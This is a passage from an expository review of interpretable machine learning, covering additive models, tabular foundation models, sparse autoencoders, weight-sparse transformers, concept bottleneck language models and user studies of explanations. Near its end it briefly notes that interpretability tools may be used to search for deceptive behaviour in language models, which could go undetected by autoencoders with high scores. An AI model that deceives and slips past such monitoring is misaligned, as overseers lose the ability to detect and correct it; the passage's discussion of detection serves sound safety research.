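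To evaluate the explanations, Tao and colleagues collected 300 questionnaires through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read a real customer's reviews, imagined being that customer, and rated the recommendations and explanations from 1 to 5. The researchers compared their method with two other explainable recommenders, EFM and MTER.

| Question | FacT, Amazon / Yelp | MTER, Amazon / Yelp | EFM, Amazon / Yelp |
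|---|---|---|---|
| Are you satisfied with the recommendations? | 4.45 / 4.30 | 3.96 / 4.06 | 3.64 / 3.45 |
| Do the explanations match your preferences? | 4.03 / 4.13 | 3.88 / 3.87 | 3.48 / 3.40 |
| Do you have any idea how we make recommendations? | 3.88 / 3.94 | 3.02 / 3.26 | 3.07 / 2.98 |

FacT's lead was statistically significant for the first and last questions but not for whether the explanations matched the customer's preferences. In a second study, participants answered questions about their own tastes and compared FacT with a factorisation whose tree asks about particular items instead of features. On the restaurant data, 70 said FacT's explanations helped them understand the recommendations better, and 34 preferred the other system's. On the Amazon data, the split was 64 to 43. These answers show that people felt they understood FacT better, but Tao and colleagues did not test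 that understanding by asking them to predict what it would recommend next.

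## Interpretable models against black boxes on tabular data

Interpretable models should do best on tables with meaningful columns, such as those in medicine, lending and insurance. On Selbæk and Hammer's eight binary classification datasets, black boxes still had a slightly higher average AUC than an additive model (0.917 against 0.900). Larger collections of datasets give a better estimate of the usual gap, which depends heavily on which black box is used for comparison.

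### Training boosted curves and optimal trees

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is an additive model that builds its curves from many tiny decision trees. The curves therefore have steps and can follow sudden jumps. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, and Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, describe the main ingredients. Training goes roughly like this:

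1. Start with flat curves, so that the model predicts the average outcome for everybody.
2. Take one feature, say age, and fit a very small tree to the model's current errors, using only age.
3. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve.
4. Do the same for the next feature, using the errors that remain, and keep cycling through all the features.
5. When the curves are finished, find the pairs of features that would reduce the remaining errors most, and add a surface for each.

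If patients over 70 stay in hospital two days longer than the model predicts, a first step with a fraction of 0.1 raises their part of the age curve by only 0.2 days. If another column, such as whether someone draws a pension, picks out exactly the same patients, full steps would give all two days to age. Small alternating steps would give about 1.05 days to age and 0.95 to the pension. Any other split of the two days would fit the data equally well, although a nearly equal one looks fairer.

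The standard method for choosing pairs, FAST, adds them greedily according to how much each reduces the error. Jia and colleagues use a black box to choose instead. They fit a foundation model to the table, hide combinations of features from it to find which ones it uses together, and give the most frequent groups to the EBM. On tables with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 features, this produced better EBMs than FAST. The black box is used only to suggest which terms to include, so a reader can still see every term of the finished model.

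Optimal sparse trees are built to use as few splits as possible. An ordinary tree-building program picks the best single split, then the next, without revising earlier ones. If the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds, neither condition may predict anything on its own. The program may then split on an irrelevant column and need far more splits than necessary. GOSDT, which builds optimal trees, searches over whole trees much as CORELS searches over rule lists. It works on yes-or-no features, so a column of ages must first be converted into questions such as "over 50?".

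### Readable models compared with one another

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve interpretable methods on 137 datasets with numeric outcomes (regression) and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes (classification). They count sixteen methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, but four appear in both groups.

They scored regression by R² and classification by F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" predictions that are right) with recall (the share of real "yes" cases that the model finds). F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a model with 80% precision and 60% recall scores about 0.69.

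In regression, EBMs had the best average rank. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with polynomial regression and IGANN, an additive model that uses neural networks to fit its curves. Linear models, single decision trees and nearest neighbours did worse. EBMs and symbolic regression did not differ statistically significantly in R², although symbolic regression did comparatively worse on larger datasets, probably because its formulas stayed very short.

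The methods were much harder to rank on classification. EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, was clearly worse, but the other five methods overlapped in performance. Billa and colleagues also could not predict which method would do best from properties such as a dataset's size or the balance of its classes, so they recommend trying several. If a small tree often does about as well as a logistic regression, an organisation that wants a readable classifier can choose whichever its staff find easier to use.

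Billa and colleagues then tested the models on shifted data. For regression, they left a quarter of the range of outcomes out of training and tested on it, which is like training a model on cheap and mid-priced houses and testing it on expensive ones. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while decision trees and polynomial regression fell in the ranking. A decision tree cannot predict prices above those in its training data, because its predictions are averages of those prices. For classification, they changed the share of "yes" cases by up to a factor of two. Both tests shift the outcomes, but real tables can also shift in other ways, for example when a hospital begins to admit older patients.

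GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method, with slightly lower accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long. Billa and colleagues call this extra training time an "interpretability tax". It seems minor for a model that a hospital trains once and uses for years, since they allowed each final model only five minutes on a single processor core. It would matter more on very large tables or for a model that needs retraining every hour.

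Because the study includes no black boxes, it doesn't measure how much accuracy a readable model loses compared with one. A developer can still use it to decide which readable model to try first.

### The gap to boosted trees and foundation models

Billa and colleagues cite *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), which concentrates on modern additive models, as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. In an earlier study, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, several of the same researchers compared five kinds of additive model with six traditional machine-learning models and found "no strict trade-off". A single readable model that beats a few black boxes would refute a strict trade-off, but the best black box could still be more accurate on most datasets. Kruschel and colleagues also rated the models' interpretability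 and gave decision trees a low rating under their criteria, which Billa and colleagues find counter-intuitive.

The accuracy gap seems to depend on whether the task is regression or classification. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares additive models with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on 24 datasets. XGBoost beat a model made only of single-feature curves on 12 of the 14 regression datasets, but on only 5 of the 10 classification datasets.

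Tabular foundation models, however, have replaced boosted trees as the most accurate black boxes on tables. Developers train these neural networks in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. A user then gives the model the labelled rows of a new table and an unlabelled row, and it predicts the missing label without further training.

The TabArena benchmark compares such models by Elo, a rating system from chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a random forest with default settings is rated 1,000, and that a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. In *TabArena* (2025), the leaders were tuned neural networks and boosted trees, with a top rating of 1,569. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a TabArena leaderboard from November 2026, in which the foundation model Kumo-Tabular has a rating of 1,957 without tuning. The ratings from the two papers are only roughly comparable because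 they depend partly on which models take part. Elo also doesn't measure the size of each win.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports accuracy figures that give a better idea of the size of the gap. It tests classifiers on four collections of datasets, with 386 dataset evaluations in total. In the last column, each collection is weighted by its number of datasets.

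| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| TICL³ (local linear model) | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% | 76.0% |

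The EBM is about 1 percentage point less accurate than CatBoost, though the two are level on two of the collections. It is about 3.5 points less accurate than the foundation model, so anyone who chooses an EBM now gives up more accuracy than before.

For these figures, Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset. Small samples usually favour simple models, but a foundation model has already learned from other tables which patterns are likely. With far more rows, the ranking could change.

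The gap was wider on 119 regression datasets. The typical error, as a share of the outcome's standard deviation, was 0.60 for the EBM, 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.48 for TabICLv2. Jia and colleagues had better results with EBMs on small regression tables. Among six models, an EBM with four selected interactions had an average rank of 2.3, ahead of XGBoost at 3.3, but TabPFN, a foundation model, came first at 1.6.

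### More curves instead of surfaces

Much of an EBM's accuracy can come from its pairwise terms, which are also the hardest part to read. If the model has a surface for hour and temperature, the hour's contribution to a prediction has no single value, because the surface depends on both features. In one EBM for bicycle hire, the effect of the hour was spread over one curve and seven surfaces.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* proposes a model called CALM, which replaces the surfaces with extra curves. On the bicycle data, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 in the morning it adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Training has three steps:

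1. Train a black box, normally XGBoost.
2. For each feature, look for simple conditions that separate cases where the black box uses the feature differently, and keep the conditions that do most to reproduce its predictions.
3. Discard the black box and fit one curve per condition to the real outcomes.

With up to two conditions per curve, CALM was never clearly worse than a model with one curve per feature. Where XGBoost beat that model, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. A third condition raised these figures to 49% and 41%, but roughly doubled the number of interactions to read. An EBM with pairwise interactions was clearly more accurate than CALM on 11 of the 24 datasets and clearly less accurate on only one. But CALM needed only about eight extra curves, while the EBM used 14 or 15 surfaces, so there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability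 even among additive models.

In one study, 25 people answered questions about how the bicycle predictions change with the hour. They answered 54% correctly using CALM's curves and 34% using the curve and surfaces. The study did not balance the order of the two formats, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the difference. A score of 54% is also rather low for a model whose main advantage is that people can read it.

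The curves are also not quite as simple as they look. Temperature has different curves before and after 6:30 a.m., so moving the hour past 6:30 also changes temperature's contribution. CALM marks such hidden jumps with a dotted line.

### A readable last step

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes KernelICL, which keeps the foundation model and makes only its last step readable. The foundation model, TabICL, turns every row into a vector. KernelICL then predicts a weighted average of the training labels, with more weight on rows whose vectors are closer to that of the row being predicted. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the last one defaulted, the predicted risk of default is 0.1.

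On 55 datasets, the best version of KernelICL was right on 82.88% of cases. A single run of TabICL scored 83.05%, its usual average over 32 runs scored 83.33%, and CatBoost scored 81.47%. Miftachov and colleagues also gave TabICL the same extra training as KernelICL but with an opaque last step, to isolate the effect of that step. This version scored 82.91%, so using KernelICL's weighted average as the last step lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

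But the average usually covers too many rows to read. In that version of KernelICL, the weights were about as spread out as if 29% of the training rows had equal weight. With 10,000 training rows, a loan officer would have to look through about 2,900 past borrowers. When Miftachov and colleagues limited the average to five rows, accuracy fell to 81.28%, slightly below CatBoost's. The trade-off therefore returns when the explanation has to be short enough to use.

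TICL³, the local linear method in the table above, gives weights to features instead of past cases. For each new case, it works as follows:

1. Start from a single linear model that imitates the foundation model's predictions for the whole training set.
2. Use the foundation model's vectors to find the 400 training rows most similar to the new case.
3. Fit another linear model to the errors that the shared one makes on those rows.
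4. Add the two models together and use the result to make the prediction.

This is close to LIME, except that the local surrogate makes the prediction. Its feature contributions add up exactly to the score for each class. The method beat CatBoost in 266 of the 386 evaluations and was 1.1 points behind the foundation model on average. But Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions do not explain how the features affected the choice of similar rows or the coefficients. Changing a feature can change the prediction even if its coefficient is zero, because different rows may then be chosen as similar.

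That hidden choice accounts for much of the model's accuracy. On ten datasets, the shared linear model alone was right on 76.1% of cases, and adding the local correction raised this to 89.9%.

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) applies the idea to an ordinary neural network by inserting a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's internal values as a set of features, only some of which are active at once. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. A separate program then takes the training cases that strongly activate each feature and describes them with a rule, such as "unmarried, aged 37 or under, with less than a certain level of education".

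XNNTab had an average F1 of 0.81 on seven datasets, compared with 0.83 for XGBoost and 0.77 for the better of a decision tree and a logistic regression on each dataset. The comparison leaves out EBMs, which would have been stronger baselines. The rules describe the features only loosely. The one above covers 61% of the cases that strongly activate its feature, and some features have no rule. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post hoc and incomplete. On the forest-cover data, an average of 115 features were active for each prediction.

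A readable last step does not seem enough to make a model interpretable by design. Most neural classifiers end in a weighted sum, and nobody considers them readable for that reason. Someone with a printed EBM can work out the prediction for a new applicant by hand, but with KernelICL or TICL³ they would first have to run the foundation model to find out which past cases count as similar. Rudin's bird classifiers have the same limitation.

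These methods still have an advantage over LIME and SHAP, because the weights they report are the ones that produced the prediction. A doctor can look up the five past patients behind a KernelICL prediction and object that one of them had a different disease. But the explanation does not show why the model treated that patient as similar. On diabetes data, Miftachov and colleagues found that KernelICL's neighbours resembled the patient especially closely in blood glucose and body mass index, both known risk factors. They had to analyse the neighbours afterwards to discover this, and that analysis is itself a post hoc explanation.

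### Curves for correlated features

Even a fully readable additive model can mislead. If two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the sums 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 12x₁ − 10x₂ make identical predictions. Depending on which one training produces, a reader could conclude that x₂ has no effect, raises the outcome or strongly lowers it.

The problem also arises when features are only related. Zhang and colleagues use an artificial dataset with seven features, in which the outcome depends directly on the first, fifth and sixth, and the fifth is roughly the square of the third. An additive model trained on those three direct features had a typical error of 0.528. With the third feature in place of the fifth, the error was 0.539. Results varied by about 0.01 between runs, so accuracy does little to help choose between two models that differ on which features matter.

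One remedy is to penalise correlation between the curves during training. With two identical features, the model then relies on just one, but the choice is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues also show that curves can lose their linear correlation and still depend on each other in more complicated ways. They prefer to let experts choose from several good models, which is a practical use of the Rashomon set. For example, a doctor may know that one of two related measurements causes the disease and the other is a symptom.

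The objection is strongest when people read the curves as facts about the world. The curves describe the model exactly, whichever version training produces, and that is all an applicant or auditor needs to understand how a lender calculates scores. Post hoc explanations of a black box have the same difficulty with correlated features, and may also be wrong about the model.

Reading a model's curves can reveal a danger that testing on held-out data would miss. If two features are always equal in the data, the model 12x₁ − 10x₂ predicts just as well as x₁ + x₂. But for a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the first gives 7 and the second gives 1.5. Held-out data from the same source contain no such case, but a reader can easily see two steep curves sloping in opposite directions.

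## Sparse autoencoders and interpretable-by-design language models

A language model represents text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers, called activations, that every layer of the network revises. Activations are harder to interpret than the columns of a table, which usually mean something to the people who use it. Even an accurate attribution to the words of a prompt would not show what the network had computed from them. Researchers therefore try to interpret the activations, either by translating them after training or by training a network that is easier to interpret.

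A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The standard measure of its accuracy is its loss, the average of −log(p) in nats, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss rises by 0.1 nats, the typical probability of the right token falls by about 10%.

### Rewriting activations as a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites an activation vector x as a few active features and then rebuilds x from them. Developers train it on the activations of a finished model, which stays fixed. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this version at OpenAI:

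z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b.

Here z has one entry per feature, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of the matrix D is the direction in which one feature pushes the activations. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimise the reconstruction error |x − x̂|². Earlier versions had no fixed k and minimised

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries of z),

where the penalty drives most entries to zero.

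Suppose x is (3, 4), b is zero and only one feature may be active. With the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder can rebuild only (3, 0) or (0, 4). Adding the feature (0.6, 0.8) lets it rebuild x exactly, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Sparse autoencoders therefore usually have many more features than x has entries.

Each feature is meant to stand for something a person can name, but nothing in the loss requires this. An autoencoder with a separate feature for every possible activation would reconstruct them all without explaining any of them. People or programs have to label the features afterwards from the texts that activate them, and the labels are often too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responds to "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still got a high score.

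Reading the features does not reduce the model's accuracy, because the model itself runs unchanged. To measure what the features leave out, researchers replace the activations x with the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ and run the later layers on that. When Gao and colleagues did this with an autoencoder of 16 million features, trained on one layer of GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

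An older score makes the same result look far better. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses it:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_original),

where L_zero is the loss after setting the layer's activations to zero. On this measure the GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2%. But zeroing a layer wrecks a language model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If zeroing raised the loss from 2 to 12 nats, for example, a reconstruction that raised it to 2.18 would score 98.2%, even though 0.18 nats is a large loss for a language model. The comparison with compute is more informative. Roughly speaking, the features of that layer miss as much as GPT-4 gained from the last 90% of its training compute.

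### High scores and unstable features

Another common score, the share of variance explained, can overstate an autoencoder's quality just as much. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on ten language models. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, because a few activations are enormous. These activations can be much the same whatever the text is about. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance, but the dominant direction accounted for about 99.89%, and the autoencoders missed a third of the remaining 0.11%.

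Delisle and Tan used small autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens of text, compared with 40 billion for the GPT-4 autoencoder, so larger ones would probably miss less.

The dominant direction also makes the features partly arbitrary. If that direction is (1, 0), one feature pointing along it can rebuild it, but so can two features at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 0.625, because their second entries cancel. Deleting the first of the pair leaves an error of −0.375 in the second entry. The deleted feature then looks important, although another training run might have split the direction differently. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

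Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred, and substitution did up to 44% less damage. But across the whole set of features, only 44% to 68% had a match in another run, so two researchers could still give rather different lists of what the same model represents.

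### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes activations at one point without showing how the network computes them. A transcoder imitates a layer's computation by turning the layer's input into a few active features and predicting the layer's output from them. Researchers can then follow how features in one layer affect features in the next. They mostly use transcoders for the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and don't change the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

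The tools now cover fairly large models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, transcoders that span several layers are available only for the two smallest models.

Replacing many layers at once is a harder test than replacing one, because each layer receives the errors of those before it. The results vary:

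- *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time.
- *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of an image generator. The new images kept the composition and style of the originals but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.
- In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), transcoders and similar replacements for attention explained more than 60% of the variance in every layer, so some layers may have lost a good deal.

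The first figure is impressive but easy to overinterpret. It comes from prompts chosen to study how a model handles memory, and two models can agree on the most likely token while giving it quite different probabilities.

### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the network itself readable by training language models in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron could take input from only a few others, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

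The models wrote Python code. To measure how readable they were, Gao and colleagues made up 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they did the following:

1. Switch off parts of the network by freezing them at their average activation.
2. Search for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that still does the task with a loss of 0.15 nats. This means a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.
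3. Count the connections in the circuit.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in unrestricted (dense) models with the same loss on ordinary code. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type from the second.

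Researchers predicted one of the model's mistakes by reading another circuit. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. With invented figures, one open bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates flat lists from nested ones. But in a nested list of 100 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.02, so the model should wrongly treat the list as flat. The real model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behaviour on a new kind of input is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a high fidelity score.

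Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run, partly because chips multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss, so the trade-off is less severe in larger models. Training for longer also lowered the loss, but generally made circuits larger. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

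No one can yet interpret a whole sparse model. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, spending about a day on each. They acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the strictest standard of faithfulness, which requires that the result stay the same when the supposedly irrelevant parts take any of their usual values, not just the average. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

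### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Since sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They connected the two at every layer with trained "bridges", which translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained the sparse model so that a mixed network, partly dense and partly sparse, would make the same predictions as the dense one.

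They then changed one readable value in the sparse model and transferred the change to the dense model. When they switched the value for the type of quotation mark from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a value that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

This turns an interpretable-by-design model into a post hoc explanation, and the dense model keeps its accuracy. But the experiments covered two tasks in a small, four-layer model, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary. Steering a dense model through a bridge also does not prove that the dense model normally uses the same circuit. To save compute, Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridged model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, instead of for everything the dense model does.

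### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts that people have named, and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. Take a model that guesses a restaurant's star rating from a written review, using the formula

stars = 3 + 1.5 × (good food) − 2 × (slow service).

If the first step scores "good food" at 0.2 and "slow service" at 0.9, the prediction is 3 + 0.3 − 1.8 = 1.5 stars. A reader who sees that the service was not slow can set that concept to 0, and the prediction becomes 3.3. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the outcomes, and penalises errors in predicting either.

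*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such models often lose accuracy because the named concepts may leave out information the task needs. The formula above, for instance, does not include price. The network may also encode the missing information in the exact probabilities it assigns to the concepts. It could learn to output 0.91 for slow service at cheap restaurants and 0.92 at expensive ones, and the second step could learn to use the difference. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes this leakage as a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness, since passing on exact probabilities improves predictions but makes the concept names misleading.

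Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied the idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, at the company Guide Labs. It generates text by filling in masked tokens. Before each prediction, it splits its final activation vector into three parts:

- Known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, which a program used to label over a trillion tokens of training text.
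- Unknown concepts, about three times as numerous, are ones the model learns without labels.
- The residual is whatever the concepts fail to capture.

The score of each possible token is exactly the sum of the three contributions. At most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at a time.

To measure how much the concepts explain, Madsen and colleagues divide the size of the known and unknown contributions by the size of the known, unknown and residual contributions. The result was 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after they trained it to follow instructions. This measure counts unknown concepts as explained, so it can be high even when known concepts contribute little. If the known concepts contributed 2 points to a score, the unknown ones 6 and the residual 1, the measure would be 8/9, or 89%, although the known concepts supplied only 22%. The known concepts' labels are also imperfect.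 Another language model rated how well each label fits the tokens its concept promotes, and the average was 3.8 out of 5.

### What Steerling gives up

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept module and conclude that it worsens performance by a small amount that stays constant as models grow. Loss did fall with scale at least as fast with the module as without it. They acknowledge that this is partly because the smallest models start at a disadvantage, since the module makes up about 89% of their parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. Their fitted curves imply that models with the module would eventually reach a lower loss, but the margins of error are too wide for this prediction to be reliable.

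Removing the residual shows the trade-off more directly. It would have automatically raised the explained share to 100%, but Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because removing it from a smaller test model reduced capability too much.

For the full-sized model, they compare Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size. The two columns average different sets of tests.

| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
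|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Madsen and colleagues describe the base model as within about 10% of its peers on average, which is roughly right. But after instruction training, Steerling is about 26% below the average of the other models. Those models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute and different data, so the table cannot show how much of the gap is due to the concepts. A comparison with an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module would show this. All the models in the table are far behind the best current ones.

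Users have some control over the text because they can push it towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to the activations. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how strongly the concept appears with how fluent the text is, this method scored 1.02 for an early version, compared with 1.16 for asking for the concept in the prompt. Further training raised the method's score to 1.15.

Steerling's main limitation is that an ordinary opaque network decides which concepts are active, so only the last step is readable. KernelICL and TICL³ have the same limitation on tables. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the entire model is understandable. They argue, fairly, that Steerling's concepts are part of the computation that produces the output, whereas an autoencoder's features may not be. They also cite evidence that randomised autoencoders match fully trained ones on some standard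 tests.

### Accuracy, coverage and cost together

| System | Accuracy when it runs | What people can read | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with an autoencoder beside it | Unchanged | One layer, with gaps | Training and running the autoencoder |
| GPT-4 with the reconstruction put in | That of a model with 10% of the training compute | All that passes through that layer, as far as the features have clear meanings | The same |
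| Weight-sparse transformer | Equal to a dense model's only with far more compute | Nearly complete circuits for a few simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Steerling-8B | Below most similar-sized models, for several possible reasons | The last step, with 88–89% going through named and unnamed concepts | 4% of parameters, plus labels for a trillion tokens |

Two of these methods can be roughly compared by how much training compute they waste. Replacing GPT-4's activations with its autoencoder's reconstructions wastes about nine tenths of the model's training compute, while a weight-sparse model wastes at least 99%. But the sparse model's circuits trace a behaviour from input to output, while the autoencoder covers only one layer. The shares of behaviour explained are even harder to compare, because one is calculated from a rise in loss, another from the number of connections and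 a third from the size of contributions to a score.

At present, the only practical option for anyone who needs the most capable model available is to run a post hoc explanation alongside it. The developer should then report the loss after substitution, preferably as equivalent compute, because it is hard to tell from scores such as 98.2% and 99.96% how much is missing. This matters most in a search for rare behaviour such as deception. Such behaviour may contribute so little to the average loss that an autoencoder can miss it entirely and still score well.

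When a less capable model is good enough, a concept bottleneck is a more practical option than a weight-sparse network because it adds little to the compute needed to run the model. An organisation could test the trade-off directly by training the same small model on its own task with and without the concepts, and checking how much of each prediction comes from named concepts.

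## Whether people understand and decide better

The post hoc argument says that an explanation adds interpretability. That is a claim about people, and fidelity scores cannot establish it, because a surrogate can match a model closely and still confuse everyone who reads it. Asking people whether they feel they understand, as Tao and colleagues did with FacT, is not enough either. Researchers therefore give people tasks, of three main kinds:

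- Predicting the model: in forward simulation, a person sees a new case and says what the model will output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case with its output and says what the model would do if some of the inputs changed.
- Noticing mistakes: the person has to recognise that an output is wrong and correct for it.
- Deciding better: the person makes the final decision with the model's help, and the researchers measure how often it is right.

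Someone can predict a model's answers perfectly and still decide no better than the model, because anyone who always follows it will be exactly as accurate as it is. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A person who overturns 10 of its wrong answers and 4 of its right ones gets 86 right. An explanation helps with this only if it shows which answers to doubt.

### Predicting the model

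Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews or used personal records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. They did this once without explanations and once with them, so the change in their accuracy measures what the explanations added. The models were wrong on half the cases, so students could not succeed just by working out the true answer. In the forward test, the explanations covered different cases from the questions, because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted score, which would give away the answer.

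The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Steps to the opposite outcome | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
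| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's 11.3 points on income records and the prototypes' 9.5 points in counterfactual tests were statistically significant, each with a margin of error of about 9 points. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons, so even these two need to be replicated.

The prototype model, which compares each case with typical ones much as Rudin's bird classifiers do, is the closest in the study to an interpretable-by-design model. It was 81.9% accurate on the income records, compared with 83.5% for the ordinary network, and the two were almost equally accurate on reviews. Its lead over LIME in counterfactual tests was well within the margin of error, so the study does not show that either approach gives people a better understanding.

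In one failure, the explanations did not show how changes to a review would affect the model's output. The model rated the review positive, and the anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The counterfactual question replaced that word with "teary" and made two other changes, so the anchor no longer applied. LIME gave small weights to all the changed words, which suggested that the output would stay the same, but the output changed to negative. Only 7 of 13 students answered correctly.

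Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students could tell which explanations helped them. For film reviews, a rating one point higher on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reports that participants predicted a detector's outputs about 13% less accurately after seeing LIME explanations than before (p = 0.006), yet rated LIME the most useful of three methods.

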